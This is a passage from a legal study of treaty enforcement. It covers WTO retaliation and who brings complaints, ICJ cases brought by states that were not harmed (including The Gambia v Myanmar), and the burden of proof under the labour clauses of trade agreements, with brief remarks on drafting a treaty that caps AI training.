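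| Ecuador, European banana rules (2000) | $450 million | $201.6 million | 45% |
| Antigua and Barbuda, American gambling laws (2007) | $3.44 billion | $21 million | 0.6% |

Spamann (2006), in *The Myth of 'Rebalancing' Retaliation in WTO Dispute Settlement Practice*, argues that the cap on retaliation does not restore the balance that the breach upset, although that is the usual explanation for it. Part of his objection is that arbitrators measure a breach by the trade it prevented, but measure retaliation by the value of all the trade it affects.

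Spamann gives the example of an unlawful 5 percent tariff on goods worth $10 billion a year. Imports fall to $9 billion, and the importing country collects $450 million in duty. The exporting country may raise tariffs on only $1 billion of goods, the value of the lost trade. Even if it stops that trade completely, its exporters still pay the $450 million. This gap disappears when a breach, such as a total ban, stops trade altogether.

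He also thinks arbitrators miscalculate losses. He argues that the true American loss over bananas was probably zero. Importers could sell their licences, so the firms that could use them most profitably would have bought them no matter who received them first. The EC could also have complied by auctioning the licences, which would have left traders with no extra profit to lose. The auction argument is weaker, because it assumes the EC would have chosen the cheapest way to comply, and nobody knows whether it would have. But he could check little of the arbitrators' work, because they published their result without the calculation.

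The rules on proof did not help much. The country that broke the rules must show that the proposed retaliation is too high, on the theory that its objection started the arbitration. Spamann points out that most legal systems make the party that wants damages prove them. If neither side's estimate convinces the arbitrators, they make their own, and then it hardly matters who had the burden of proof. Spamann suggests that they may have been choosing the midpoint between the two sides' estimates. The gambling award, made a year after his article, does not fit this explanation, since the midpoint would have been about $1.7 billion.

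The value of an award depends heavily on which country holds it. The United States put duties of 100 percent on European goods such as handbags and bed linen, and lifted them in 2001 after the EC agreed to change its licences. Ecuador had permission to retaliate by a slightly larger amount but never did. Because it bought too little from Europe for tariffs to hurt anyone but its own consumers, the arbitrators had also let it suspend protection for European copyrights and other intellectual property. Antigua received similar permission against the United States and had not used it ten years later.

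The cap does not apply to banned export subsidies, for which the subsidies agreement allows "appropriate" countermeasures. In 2002 arbitrators let the EC retaliate against American tax breaks for exporters by $4.04 billion a year, the full value of the subsidy, without calculating how much the subsidy had harmed Europe. But the award of $3.99 billion a year over American aid to Boeing, which Raja reported in 2020, had to match the subsidy's adverse effects. Negotiators can therefore write rules that do not tie a penalty to the complainant's loss.

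### Who complains and who stays silent

The WTO has no official who can start a case. Alexovičová (2024), in *Enforcement of Multilateral Trade Regulation by Non-State Actors*, notes that the organization lacks a "guardian of the treaty", so a breach can last indefinitely if no member thinks it worth challenging. Members regularly review each other's trade policies, but under WTO rules these reviews are not a basis for enforcement.

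By early 2021 the United States had filed more than 120 complaints and the EU more than 100, together over a third of the total. Brazil, Mexico and India had each filed more than twenty. Among the several dozen least developed countries, only Bangladesh had filed one. In 2004 it challenged India's duties on Bangladeshi batteries, and India removed them within two years.

Large economies trade more and therefore meet more barriers, so these numbers do not prove that the system is biased. Henrik Horn, Petros Mavroidis and Håkan Nordström tried to allow for this in *Is the Use of the WTO Dispute Settlement System Biased?* (1999). They assumed that each product a country sells to each foreign market has the same chance of meeting an unlawful barrier. A country that sells 50 products in 20 markets then has 1,000 chances, while one that sells five products in four markets has 20. The larger exporter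 should file 50 times as many complaints even if both governments are equally willing to sue.

The three economists compared this benchmark with the complaints of 1995 to 1998 and found that the variety of a country's exports explained much of the pattern. They counted only trade flows above a minimum value, since a government won't litigate over a few thousand dollars. This cutoff is realistic, but it means the benchmark doesn't count one of the main disadvantages of small exporters as bias. A case costs roughly the same whether the market is worth a million dollars or a billion, so many breaches that hurt small exporters are not worth challenging.

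In *Participation in WTO Dispute Settlement* (2005), the economist Chad Bown studied disputes from 1995 to 2000. He identified the countries that exported the disputed product to the accused member and examined which of them joined the case. For a given value of exports, a country was less likely to take part if it was poor, could not retaliate effectively, depended on the accused member for aid or had a preferential trade agreement with it. A government may thus have standing and a real loss and still not take part.

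In a second study that year, Bown looked at American import duties and similar measures, imposed between 1992 and 2003, that other members could have challenged. Few did. Governments were more likely to complain when more trade was at stake and when they could retaliate. They were less likely to complain when the injured industry could retaliate by asking for duties of its own, which Bown called "vigilante justice". Neither study shows how many breaches go unchallenged, because the court rules only on measures that a member contests.

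### Should companies be able to sue?

According to Alexovičová, almost all, if not all, WTO disputes have a trader behind them, and firms often supply the evidence and even the lawyers. But only a government can file a case, and it weighs its relations with the other country as well as the firm's losses. If firms could sue, either in national courts or at the WTO, governments would no longer decide whether a case goes ahead. Foreign investors have long had such a right under thousands of investment treaties.

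Supporters of private cases argue that firms care less than governments about diplomatic relations. A government that breaks similar rules may also hesitate to accuse another, while firms have no breaches of their own to hide. Private cases could help small firms with little influence on ministers, and could compensate exporters in unrelated industries who lose sales when another country retaliates against their government.

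Opponents reply that trade rules are bargains between countries, meant to benefit each economy as a whole and not every trader in it. They argue that well-organised industries would bring most of the cases, whatever the effect on everyone else, and that courts would take decisions away from elected governments. The United States, the EU, China and India all refuse to let firms rely directly on WTO rules in their courts. The EU's top court has partly justified its refusal by noting that the EU's main trading partners do the same.

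Alexovičová finds many of the legal objections to letting firms bring cases weak, since a government could use the same exceptions against a firm as against another member. She gives more weight to the political objection that governments accept far-reaching rules partly because they can negotiate a way out after a breach, and would probably promise less if any company could enforce those rules. Investment treaties support her point, because many states have narrowed investors' rights after losing cases over their regulations. She proposes instead that every member have an official contact point, as the EU already does, where firms can report breaches and learn what their government has done.

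Her argument is convincing for trade, where a breach usually costs some company money and gives that company a reason to report it. Letting injured firms sue would add little to a treaty whose breach has not yet injured anyone. The Aarhus Convention avoids this problem by letting any member of the public complain.

### Appeals that nobody hears

The Appellate Body needs three judges to hear a case, and WTO members appoint them by consensus. The United States blocked the reappointment of one judge in 2016 and every appointment from 2017 onwards, arguing that the judges had added obligations that governments never accepted. Since December 2019 the Appellate Body has had too few judges to hear cases.

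Reverse consensus still protects panel reports, but only until someone appeals. The Dispute Settlement Body may not consider a report until the appeal is complete, and the Appellate Body has no members to complete one. A losing member can therefore block a ruling by appealing "into the void", which in effect restores the veto that losers had before 1995. The United States did this in a dispute with India over steel, within days of the Appellate Body losing its quorum. Others followed, including Indonesia after it lost a case over its ban on exporting nickel ore. By 2025 about thirty appeals were waiting.

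The EU and a group of other members responded in 2020 with the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement. Its members promise to send appeals in disputes between them to arbitrators, under an existing arbitration clause in the Dispute Settlement Understanding. China, Brazil, Canada, Australia and Japan belong to it, while the United States and India do not. It has produced few rulings. In 2022 arbitrators decided a dispute between the EU and Colombia over frozen fries, and in 2025 one between the EU and China over patent lawsuits. The arrangement may also discourage appeals, since a member that loses a case against another member can't delay the outcome by appealing to an Appellate Body that has no judges.

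In 2021 the EU gave itself the power to retaliate against members outside the interim appeal arrangement if they block a ruling by appealing to the WTO's Appellate Body, which has no judges left to hear the case. The EU then decides how much harm it has suffered, without the arbitrators who would normally check the figure. Other governments have turned to regional and bilateral trade agreements. Claussen, in *The Future of Trade Agreement Dispute Settlement Provisions*, finds that 46 percent of the 727 agreements in one database provide for arbitration. Governments rarely used these clauses for decades, but they have brought more cases in recent years, partly because of the trouble at the WTO.

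In 2022 WTO members promised to restore a fully working dispute settlement system by 2024. Negotiators produced a draft in early 2024 that would have tightened deadlines and encouraged mediation, but it left the question of appeals open, and the members missed their 2024 target. About 130 members have backed a proposal to start filling the empty seats on the Appellate Body. The United States had rejected it more than eighty times by the middle of 2025, and at the end of that year members still had not agreed on how to revive or replace the body.

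## 1966 to 2026: states that were not harmed go to court

A WTO member can complain about almost any breach without showing that it lost anything. The International Court of Justice in The Hague has no such rule. It hears cases under hundreds of treaties, and most of them do not specify whether an unharmed party may sue. In 1966 the court turned away a case brought by unharmed parties. In November 2026 The Gambia, a West African state thousands of miles from Myanmar, won a ruling that Myanmar had committed genocide.

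### Ethiopia and Liberia lose on a casting vote

After the First World War the League of Nations gave South Africa a mandate to govern South West Africa, now Namibia, and to promote the well-being of its people. South Africa imposed apartheid there. In November 1960 Ethiopia and Liberia, both former League members, took South Africa to the Court under a clause that allowed another League member to bring "any dispute whatever" about the mandate's terms.

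The judges accepted the case in 1962 by eight votes to seven. In July 1966, after hearing the arguments, they divided seven to seven on whether the two states had any "legal right or interest" in the subject of their complaint. The president, Sir Percy Spender, used his casting vote to break the tie against them. A newspaper report of the time, *The Implications of the S.-West Africa Judgment*, pointed out that six of the seven judges who rejected the case had been on the losing side in 1962. By 1966, one judge from the 1962 majority had died and another had fallen ill. *Dissenting Opinion of Judge Padilla Nervo* objected that the decision rested on a "technical or statutory majority".

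The judges on the winning side read South Africa's duties towards the inhabitants as promises to the League as an institution, which no single member could enforce. A member could sue only over the few clauses that protected its own interests, such as the right of its missionaries to work in the territory. Ethiopia could therefore have sued over a missionary whom South Africa turned away, but not over apartheid. The League had dissolved in 1946, so on this reading nobody was left who could bring a binding case over the duties towards the inhabitants. Judge Jessup, the American member of the Court, replied in dissent that states had long held legal interests in matters that did them no harm, and that earlier treaties on minorities had let outside states sue.

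The Court changed direction four years later. Belgium sued Spain on behalf of Belgian shareholders in Barcelona Traction, a bankrupt Canadian electricity company, and lost because only Canada could claim for the company. The judges explained that Belgium needed a right of its own, and contrasted ordinary duties between two states with duties that a state owes to the international community as a whole. Their examples were the bans on aggression and genocide and the protection of people from slavery and racial discrimination. In such matters, they wrote, "all States can be held to have a legal interest".

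Lawyers call these obligations *erga omnes*, meaning "towards all". A treaty can create a narrower version, an obligation *erga omnes partes*, which every party has a legal interest in seeing observed. The Barcelona Traction passage did not affect the outcome. In a later passage the judges partly retracted it, noting that worldwide human rights treaties did not let a state protect victims of other nationalities.

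### What Articles 42 and 48 allow

The International Law Commission tried to clarify this in its 2001 rules on state responsibility. Suppose a treaty bans dumping waste in a shared sea, and one party's waste fouls a second party's beaches while a third party's stay clean. Under Article 42, the second party is an injured state because the breach specially affects it. It can demand that the dumping stop, ask for guarantees against a repeat, and claim reparation for its beaches. It can also take countermeasures, which are normally unlawful acts such as suspending a treaty duty it owes to the polluter.

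The third party comes under Article 48, which lets any party act if the duty protects a collective interest of the group. Like an injured state, the third party can demand that the breach stop and not be repeated, but it can ask for reparation only on behalf of the injured state or the people the duty protects. The Commission left open whether the third party may take countermeasures.

Article 42 also covers a breach that radically changes the position of all the other parties. The Commission's example is a disarmament treaty, where each state disarms only because the others do, so a breach by one injures all the rest. A cap on AI training could well qualify, since a government that restrains its own developers probably does so on condition that its rivals do the same. Every other party could then claim in its own right. But a training run slightly above the limit might not change anyone's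 position radically, so drafters would be unwise to depend on this provision.

The Commission admitted that the right to seek reparation for others went further than existing law and called it "progressive development". For twenty-five years hardly any state tried to use it.

### A torture suspect and a whaling fleet

Hissène Habré ruled Chad from 1982 to 1990 and then fled to Senegal. Belgium, where some of his alleged victims had filed complaints, asked Senegal to try him or hand him over, as the UN Convention against Torture requires. When Senegal did neither, Belgium went to the Court. Senegal answered that none of the alleged victims had been Belgian at the time of the crimes.

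In 2012 the Court held that Belgium could sue without a special interest of its own. All parties to the convention shared an interest in preventing torture and punishing torturers, so each owed the duty to investigate and prosecute to all the others. The judges reasoned that if a state needed a special interest to complain, in many cases nobody could. Belgium still had to show that it was a party, that a dispute existed, and that it had first tried negotiation and arbitration, as the convention requires. It won, and an African tribunal in Dakar convicted Habré in 2016.

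Judge Xue of China dissented. She argued that an interest in seeing a treaty obeyed is not the same as a right to sue over it, and that the Court had read too much into Barcelona Traction. Judge Skotnikov of Russia agreed with the outcome but also doubted the reasoning. The convention lets a state opt out of the Court's jurisdiction when it joins, which he found hard to reconcile with a duty that every other party may enforce. But a state that opts out still owes the duty to every party and has refused only one forum for disputes about it, which weakens his objection.

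Australia sued Japan in 2010 over whaling in the Antarctic, which Japan defended under an exception for scientific research. When a judge asked at the hearing what injury Australia had suffered, Australia replied that it was upholding a collective interest shared by every party to the whaling convention. Australia won in 2014, which shows that a state can win on this basis, but Japan had not contested Australia's standing and the judgment does not discuss it.

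The whaling case is more instructive on proof. The judges expected Japan, which had issued the permits, to explain why its programme needed to kill so many whales. They found by twelve votes to four that the programme was not for scientific research, largely because Japan could not justify its numbers. Judge Owada, a Japanese dissenter, objected that courts should presume good faith, which would have left Australia to show that the programme was unreasonable. The case raised a difficulty similar to that in WTO disputes where the respondent holds the evidence, and here the duty to explain decided the outcome.

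### The Gambia sues Myanmar

In 2017 Myanmar's army attacked the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority, and more than 700,000 of them fled to Bangladesh. The Gambia filed its case against Myanmar in November 2019 under the Genocide Convention of 1948. Article IX of the convention, which the International Court of Justice (2022) quotes in its ruling on Myanmar's objections, lets any party to a dispute about the treaty's "interpretation, application or fulfilment" take it to the Court, and doesn't mention harm.

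Myanmar argued that the real complainant was the Organisation of Islamic Cooperation, a group of 57 states that supported the case and could not sue for itself. It also argued that The Gambia had lost nothing, and that if any state could sue, it was Bangladesh, which had taken in the refugees. Bangladesh had refused to accept Article IX when it joined the convention. The Court rejected Myanmar's arguments in 2022. It held that any party may invoke the common interest in preventing genocide, and that the position of a specially affected neighbour does not limit the other parties' right to do so. Only Judge Xue voted against The Gambia on standing. Kress (2022), in *Declaration of Judge ad hoc Kress*, stressed that a party does not have to show a separate interest.

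On 19 November 2026 the Court decided by nine votes to six that Myanmar had committed genocide. Mail & Guardian's *ICJ finds Myanmar committed genocide against Rohingya in historic ruling* (2026) reports that the judges ordered Myanmar to make reparation, including by helping refugees return, and to report on its progress within two years. They have not yet set compensation. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Reparation for the Rohingya* (2026), this was the first time the Court had ordered reparation at the request of a state that was not injured. Myanmar had argued that states had almost never made such claims. But the judges refused The Gambia's most ambitious request, an order that Myanmar grant citizenship to all Rohingya.

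South Africa relied on the same standing when it sued Israel over Gaza on 29 December 2023. Israel, which denies committing genocide, did not challenge South Africa's standing at the first hearing but argued that the two states had no real dispute. Four weeks after the filing, the Court ordered Israel to take measures to prevent genocidal acts. At that stage an applicant only has to show that the rights it wants to protect are plausible and face an urgent risk of irreparable harm. Judge Sebutinde of Uganda voted against every measure because she saw no plausible sign of genocidal intent and considered the conflict essentially political. Israel's last written reply is not due until May 2029, so a judgment on whether it broke the convention is unlikely before then.

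### How much proof the Court wants

An applicant with standing must still prove its case. The Court normally expects the party alleging a fact to prove it, and the standard rises with the gravity of the charge. In its 2007 judgment on Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia, the Court required "fully conclusive" evidence. Governments rarely announce a plan to destroy a people, so applicants usually have to infer the intent from what soldiers did. In its 2015 judgment on Croatia's case against Serbia, the Court held that genocidal intent must then be the only inference a court could reasonably draw. Neither Bosnia nor Croatia could prove that Serbia's government had committed genocide. A few months before the Myanmar judgment, Opinio Juris' *From Fact Finding to Fact Proving at the ICJ* (2026) argued that these tests made genocide findings rare by design.

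The Gambia met them, although Myanmar had kept investigators out. Aceris Law's *ICJ Finds Myanmar Responsible For Rohingya Genocide* (2026) reports that the judges used witness accounts, satellite images and the reports of a UN fact-finding mission. They accepted the mission's facts as generally reliable, even though it had used a lower standard of proof, and ignored its legal conclusions. Because Myanmar controlled much of the evidence and had not cooperated, they drew inferences against it more freely on matters that only it could know. They did not reverse the burden of proof, so Myanmar did not have to disprove genocide.

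The method goes back to the Court's first case. In 1946 two British warships struck mines in Albanian waters. Britain could not investigate on Albanian soil, and nobody could show who had laid the mines. The Court ruled in 1949 that the burden of proof stayed with Britain, but that a victim may rely more on circumstantial evidence when another state controls the territory, provided the inferences leave no room for reasonable doubt. Albania had watched that coast so closely that it must have known about the mines, and the Court held it responsible for failing to warn the ships. A complainant could make the same argument under a treaty that obliges governments to report or prevent a forbidden AI run, but would still need some outside evidence.

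The burden can also shift toward the respondent when only an official would have the document needed as proof. In a 2010 case about a Guinean businessman whom the Democratic Republic of the Congo had expelled, the judges noted that a person can hardly prove that officials failed to do something, such as inform him of the charges, but the authority can usually show that it did.

Six judges objected that the majority in the Myanmar case had not ruled out other reasonable explanations and had diluted the test by adding up pieces of context, according to Akin's *ICJ Renders Historic Judgment In The Myanmar Genocide Case* (2026). Myanmar had offered counter-insurgency, forced displacement and collective punishment as explanations. The majority answered that genocidal intent can exist alongside other aims. All the judges agreed on this point, according to Klamberg's *The Only Reasonable Inference*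 (2026), but they disagreed about what the evidence allowed. In EJIL: Talk!'s *Did the Court Change its Approach to Defining or Proving Genocidal Intent* (2026), the lawyer Marko Milanovic finds some truth in the dissenters' criticism. He thinks the Court kept its strict tests but weighed the evidence in a "substantially more flexible" way than before, and that this was legitimate on the whole.

The judges also divided nine to six on whether Myanmar had failed to prevent genocide, but two other votes were less close. *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, an online guide to the judgment, reports votes of eleven to four on its failure to punish those responsible and fourteen to one on its failure to pass the laws that the convention requires. The judges could see that a law was missing without inferring anyone's intentions. The Court also requires a high level of certainty, but not fully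 conclusive evidence, for allegations that a state failed to prevent or punish genocide.

### Consent, and a dispute that did not exist

No state has to appear before the Court unless it has agreed to, through a clause in a treaty, a general declaration or a special agreement. Fewer than half of the UN's members have made a general declaration, and neither the United States nor China has one in force. Consent is required however important the rule is. Portugal sued Australia over its treaty with Indonesia about the seabed off East Timor. In 1995 the judges agreed that the Timorese people's right to self-determination was owed to all, but refused to decide the case because Indonesia had not consented. In 2006 they declined to hear a genocide claim against Rwanda, which had entered a reservation to Article IX of the Genocide Convention. The United States and China have reservations to the same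 article, so The Gambia could not have sued either of them as it sued Myanmar.

Governments can also withdraw consent after losing a case or fearing they will lose one. Japan excluded disputes about marine life from its general declaration in 2015 and left the whaling convention in 2019. Withdrawing does not end a case that has already been filed. Nicaragua sued Colombia in November 2013, one day before Colombia's withdrawal from a regional treaty took effect, and the Court still heard the case.

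The Marshall Islands, where the United States tested 67 nuclear weapons, failed for a different reason. In April 2014 it sued all nine nuclear-armed states for failing to negotiate disarmament in good faith. Only Britain, India and Pakistan had accepted the Court's jurisdiction in advance, so the other six cases did not proceed. In October 2016 the Court dismissed the remaining three because no dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed them. It held that a dispute exists only if the respondent was aware, or could not have been unaware, that the applicant opposed its views. The Marshall Islands had criticised the nuclear states as a group, at a conference in Mexico that Britain did not attend, but had not identified what Britain was doing wrong.

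The judges divided eight to eight in the British case, and the president's casting vote again ended it. Judge Crawford of Australia, who had guided the 2001 rules through the Commission, objected that earlier cases had not required such awareness, and that the two governments plainly disagreed by the time they were in court. He seems right that the requirement achieves little, since a letter sent a month before filing would have satisfied it. The Gambia took this precaution in 2019, sending Myanmar a formal note a month before it filed, and the Court treated Myanmar's silence as evidence of a dispute. Britain changed its declaration in 2017 to exclude most cases about nuclear weapons.

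A judgment also has to be enforced. AFP's *Myanmar says international court's genocide ruling 'not fair'* (2026) reports that Myanmar's government has rejected the ruling as unfair. If Myanmar ignores it, The Gambia can turn to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member could veto action.

### The climate opinion on harm and cause

The General Assembly can ask the Court for advice without anyone's consent, because an advisory opinion does not bind the states concerned. Vanuatu and other island states used this route on climate change. In July 2025 the judges unanimously advised that states owe their main duties to protect the climate under the climate treaties to every other party, and those under general international law to every state. Any state may therefore invoke the responsibility of one that breaks them, even if it has suffered no injury, though it can then claim only what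 Article 48 allows.

A commentator at the NUS Centre for International Law considers this a significant departure from the Court's earlier rulings, made in just "five terse paragraphs". Until then the Court had upheld such claims only between parties to a treaty. However, invoking responsibility means making a formal claim, and a judge still can't rule on that claim without the other state's consent.

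Under the opinion, a claimant also need not prove that a state's emissions caused damage to show that the state broke its duty. To obtain reparation, however, the claimant must show a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the breach and the injury. For climate change, the judges divided this into two questions. The first is whether a given heatwave, storm or trend results from human emissions, which science can often answer. The second is how far the damage is attributable to a particular state, which a court must decide case by case. The judges accepted that the link is more tenuous than with local pollution, but not that it is impossible to prove. A state is not excused because others also contributed, and it may be responsible for failing to regulate private companies.

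This helps a complainant trying to stop a breach. It is less useful to one seeking money, because the opinion does not set any state's share of the damage and no court has yet applied the test to a claim for climate damage between states.

### What a treaty clause has to say

The Court has let unharmed parties sue under the Genocide Convention and the Convention against Torture, although neither treaty expressly gives them that right. It inferred the right from each treaty's purpose. But it has clearly done so only for atrocities, and some judges may see a limit on computation as more of a technical bargain. Chen (2026), in *Implications of the ICJ's Advisory Opinion on Climate Change*, identifies two standards that the Court endorsed in 2025, a common interest and the importance of the rights involved. The Court omitted a third, whether the parties perform the duty other than as an exchange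 between pairs of states. An AI treaty would meet the common interest standard fairly easily if its preamble describes the danger as one to all parties. It is harder to predict whether the rights involved would be important enough, particularly while scientists disagree about the danger.

Drafters can remove doubt about whether an unharmed state may bring a case by adding one sentence to the treaty. The European Convention on Human Rights lets any party refer "any alleged breach" by another. In 1967 Denmark, Norway, Sweden and the Netherlands used this right against the military government of Greece, although it had harmed none of them. An AI treaty could use the same words and add that the complainant need not show injury. It should also state which remedies an unharmed party may claim, since the 2026 order for reparation rests on a single judgment.

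To give a court or tribunal jurisdiction, the treaty must name it. The treaty must also forbid reservations to that clause, or the states that matter most may opt out, as they did from Article IX of the Genocide Convention. A long notice period for withdrawal would give other states time to file. To prevent dismissals like those of the Marshall Islands' cases, which failed for lack of a dispute, the clause could provide that a dispute exists once a party has sent a written complaint and thirty days have passed without a settlement.

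## 2008 to 2026: labour clauses shift the burden to the accused state

The Genocide Convention protects people inside the accused state, so a government that sues over a breach has usually lost nothing itself. The same is true of the workers' rights that governments began adding to trade agreements in the 1990s. When Guatemala lets a factory sack its union leaders, the United States suffers no direct injury, although American manufacturers may face a cheaper competitor. Because of this concern about competition, many labour clauses cover only breaches that affect trade, so a complainant must prove an effect on trade as well as a failure to protect workers.

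### Nine years over Guatemala

In April 2008 the AFL-CIO, the largest American union federation, and six Guatemalan workers' organisations petitioned the US Labor Department under CAFTA-DR, a trade agreement between the United States, the Dominican Republic and five Central American countries. *Leveraging Trade Agreements for Labor Law Enforcement* (Paiement, 2018) reports their complaints that labour inspectors could not get into factories, that courts did not enforce their own orders to reinstate sacked workers, and that the authorities had not properly investigated the murders of union leaders.

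The unions could petition, but only a government could bring a case. The Labor Department sent officials to Guatemala and in January 2009 recommended reviewing the matter again in six months. The United States asked for formal talks in July 2010 and for an arbitration panel in August 2011. The two governments suspended the case several times while they negotiated, and in 2013 agreed on a plan to improve enforcement. In September 2014 the United States revived the case, saying that Guatemala had not kept key promises in the plan. One of the three panel members resigned in November 2015, five months after the hearing, and Guatemala had to choose a replacement. The panel issued its ruling on 14 June 2017. Even if the United States had won, Guatemala would have faced only a fine, because the agreement reserved trade sanctions for commercial breaches.

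The CAFTA-DR arbitral panel's *In the Matter of Guatemala* (2017) was the first ruling in a labour dispute under a trade agreement. Under Article 16.2.1(a), a government breaches the agreement if it fails to enforce its labour laws effectively, through a "sustained or recurring course of action or inaction" and "in a manner affecting ...". The panel found that Guatemalan courts had failed to enforce orders protecting 74 workers at eight workplaces, whose employers had sacked them over union activity. The United States still lost, because it had not proved the required effect on trade.

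### What counts as affecting trade

The panel rejected Guatemala's argument that a complainant had to show a change in prices or in the flow of goods. An employer that saves money by breaking labour law may keep the savings as profit, and exchange rates or material costs may hide any effect on prices. Competitors abroad may also cut wages to keep their market share, leaving the volume of trade unchanged. The panel had no power to make employers hand over their accounts, so Guatemala's reading would often have made a breach impossible to prove.

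The United States argued that a failure to enforce labour laws affects trade if it changes the conditions of competition, and that any saving on labour costs by an exporter does so. It cited WTO rulings that read the word "affecting" broadly. The panel agreed that the test concerned competition but not that every saving counted. It reasoned that "affecting" in the WTO rules only defines which laws a rule covers, whereas under CAFTA-DR a complainant must prove the effect on trade. If any saving were enough, a complainant would only have to show that the employer was an exporter.

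The panel therefore asked whether a failure gave "some competitive advantage" to an employer engaged in trade between the parties. A complainant had to show that the employer exported to another party or competed with imports from one, how the failure had benefited that employer, and that the benefit was large enough to matter. The complainant did not have to quantify the benefit precisely or obtain the employer's records, and the panel was willing to infer an advantage from the circumstances. But some failures would be too brief, too local or too small to give an employer such an advantage.

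Trade law's older presumption, that a breach is harmful unless the accused government shows otherwise, could not help the United States. It applies only after a complainant has established a breach, and in this case the United States had to prove an effect on trade to establish one.

Only one of the eight employers met the test.

| Employer | What the courts failed to do | Did the employer gain an advantage? |
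|---|---|---|
| Four companies that loaded ships at the Port of Quetzal | Enforce orders to reinstate and compensate sacked workers, in one case for about six years | Not proved: no evidence that exporters paid less |
| Avandia, garments | Reinstate nine union leaders properly within nine months | Yes |
| Fribo, garments | Reinstate 15 workers for over three months, and secure back pay for seven | Not proved: no evidence that the delay weakened the union |
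| Alianza, garments | Enforce an order to reinstate one worker | Not proved: one dismissal was not enough by itself |
| Solesa, rubber | Enforce the reinstatement of two workers | Not proved: no sound evidence that it exported to another party |

Avandia had sacked the entire provisional committee of a new union just as the union tried to start bargaining. The panel had no direct evidence of the effect on other workers, but it concluded that nobody could have organised a union there for a substantial time. Removing the risk of a union gave Avandia an advantage.

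The port companies did not compete with foreign ports, so the United States had to show that exporters who used them had gained. It had to prove that Guatemalan exporters shipped through the port to other CAFTA-DR countries, that these companies handled the goods, that the companies' costs fell, and that they passed on enough of the savings to help the exporters. The United States proved that exporters used the port, but only one company's workers described loading goods for the American market. The panel had no information on how much of an exporter's costs went on loading. A body with links to the state hired the loading companies, so the panel could not assume that competition had forced them to cut their fees.

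Avandia alone did not establish a breach. The failures that affected trade had to form a "course" themselves, and one failure at one factory did not. The panel had assumed, for the sake of argument, that the failures at all eight workplaces formed a course, though some members doubted even that because eight workplaces over five years seemed few. The complainant could instead have shown that the failures together had encouraged employers generally to break the law, but the panel saw no evidence of this.

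A second American claim, about poor labour inspections, was less successful. Most of the events happened after the United States asked for a panel, so the panel did not consider them when deciding whether there was a breach. It found one proven failure among the earlier events.

### Critics and the panel's chair

The US Trade Representative's office said the panel had "incorrectly concluded" that the failures did not affect trade, according to Inside U.S. Trade's *USTR faults panel for 'incorrectly' concluding Guatemala labor violations did not affect trade*. The AFL-CIO and Democratic lawmakers took the loss as proof that labour chapters in US trade agreements did not work.

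Many scholars were also critical. Paiement thought the test would make it hard for workers' advocates to use trade agreements, and doubted that these agreements were a good way to enforce labour rights. He pointed out that campaign groups could contribute little to the case. The United States had kept its witnesses anonymous to protect them, so the groups did not know which workplaces it was relying on, and the panel could not consider their submissions. Other critics argued that a complainant would need confidential figures on an employer's costs, sales and profits.

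Kevin Banks, a Canadian law professor who chaired the panel, replied in his own name in *Fit for Purpose?* (2021), arguing that the critics misread the ruling. The panel found an advantage at Avandia without seeing any company accounts. At the other factories, a union organiser's statement that a recruiting campaign had collapsed after the dismissals would have helped to prove an advantage. The United States submitted many statements from workers, but none about this.

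Banks is persuasive on the garment factories but less so on the port companies, because a dock worker could hardly have known what share of an exporter's costs went on loading, or whether lower wages led to lower fees. The United States also prepared its evidence before anyone knew what the test would be. Under the CAFTA-DR rules, each side submitted its evidence with its written arguments, nobody questioned witnesses at the hearing, and the panel could seek outside information only if both governments agreed.

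He accepts that such cases are hard to prove and thinks procedural rules should address this. Employers hold most of the evidence in ordinary labour disputes too, so national laws often require the employer to disprove a claim once the worker has made a prima facie case.

### A presumption in the next agreement

The United States, Mexico and Canada were then renegotiating their own trade agreement, and the result, the USMCA, took effect in 2020. Its labour chapter keeps the ban on a sustained or recurring failure to enforce labour law "in a manner affecting trade or investment", but footnotes change what a complainant has to prove.

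A footnote, which Banks quotes, defines when a failure affects trade. The failure must involve a person or industry whose goods or services are "traded between the Parties" or compete with those of another party, or that has an investment in the country at fault. The definition does not require proof that an employer gained an advantage.

The other change is a rebuttable presumption, added after a 2019 deal between members of the US House of Representatives and the Trump administration. The Congressional Research Service's *USMCA* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, explains that a failure to enforce labour laws is now presumed to affect trade or investment unless the accused government shows otherwise. That government is usually better placed than its accuser to find out what a local factory sells and to whom.

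Under these rules, the United States would probably have proved the effect on trade in the Guatemalan case. Customs records showed that all three garment makers exported to the United States. American import figures covered Guatemala's rubber industry, so the United States would not have needed to prove that Solesa itself exported. Guatemala would have had to show that the port companies fell outside the definition. The United States would still have had to establish a sustained or recurring course of failures, which the panel had doubted.

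The drafters also removed a defence available under CAFTA-DR, which excused a government whose failure came from a genuine decision about where to spend its enforcement money, although the panel held that Guatemala would have to prove this. The labour chapter in Global Affairs Canada's *Canada-United States-Mexico Agreement (CUSMA)*, the Canadian name for the same treaty, provides that such a decision does not excuse a breach.

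Lawyers disagree about whether the new footnote corrected a mistake or changed what the governments had agreed. If it only clarified what they had always meant, it could guide panels under older agreements, and Banks lists eleven others with similar wording. Banks thinks the footnote goes further, because the older clause dealt with particular failures that distort competition, whereas the USMCA comes closer to setting common labour rules for one economic area. Extending that reading to older agreements would take a novel legal argument or new text.

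### Korea and a clause without a trade test

The European Union's trade agreement with South Korea, applied since 2011, includes a promise on labour rights that does not mention an effect on trade. According to IISD's *The “trade-related” conundrum of the EU–Korea FTA Expert Panel* (2021), both sides "commit to respecting, promoting and realising" rights such as freedom of association, in line with their duties as members of the International Labour Organization (ILO). The EU asked for a panel of experts in July 2019, arguing that Korean law restricted unions and that Korea had done too little to ratify the main ILO conventions.

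Korea answered that the chapter covered only trade-related aspects of labour, and that the EU had not shown any. In January 2021 the panel rejected this defence and found that Korean law breached the promise on freedom of association. It also ruled that the commitments applied, in EU Reporter's words, "regardless of their effect on trade". The ruling "confounded expectations", according to *Enforceable social clauses in trade agreements with bite*. It does not directly contradict the Guatemalan ruling, because CAFTA-DR made the effect on trade part of the obligation and the Korean clause did not.

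The EU therefore did not have to prove any commercial advantage, but the panel made recommendations rather than imposing a penalty. *The EU-Korea Labour Dispute* reports that Korea ratified three ILO conventions as a result. European trade unions wanted more, and complained in ETUC's *Korea trade breach shows need for EU sanctions over labour violations* that Korea had made little progress in the ten years since the agreement. *Adjudicating Sustainability Standards under FTAs* raises the opposite concern, that the case supports developing countries' doubts about settling labour reforms through trade agreements at all. A government may well promise less if it expects a panel to review its labour law whether or not trade suffers.

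### Complaints about a single factory

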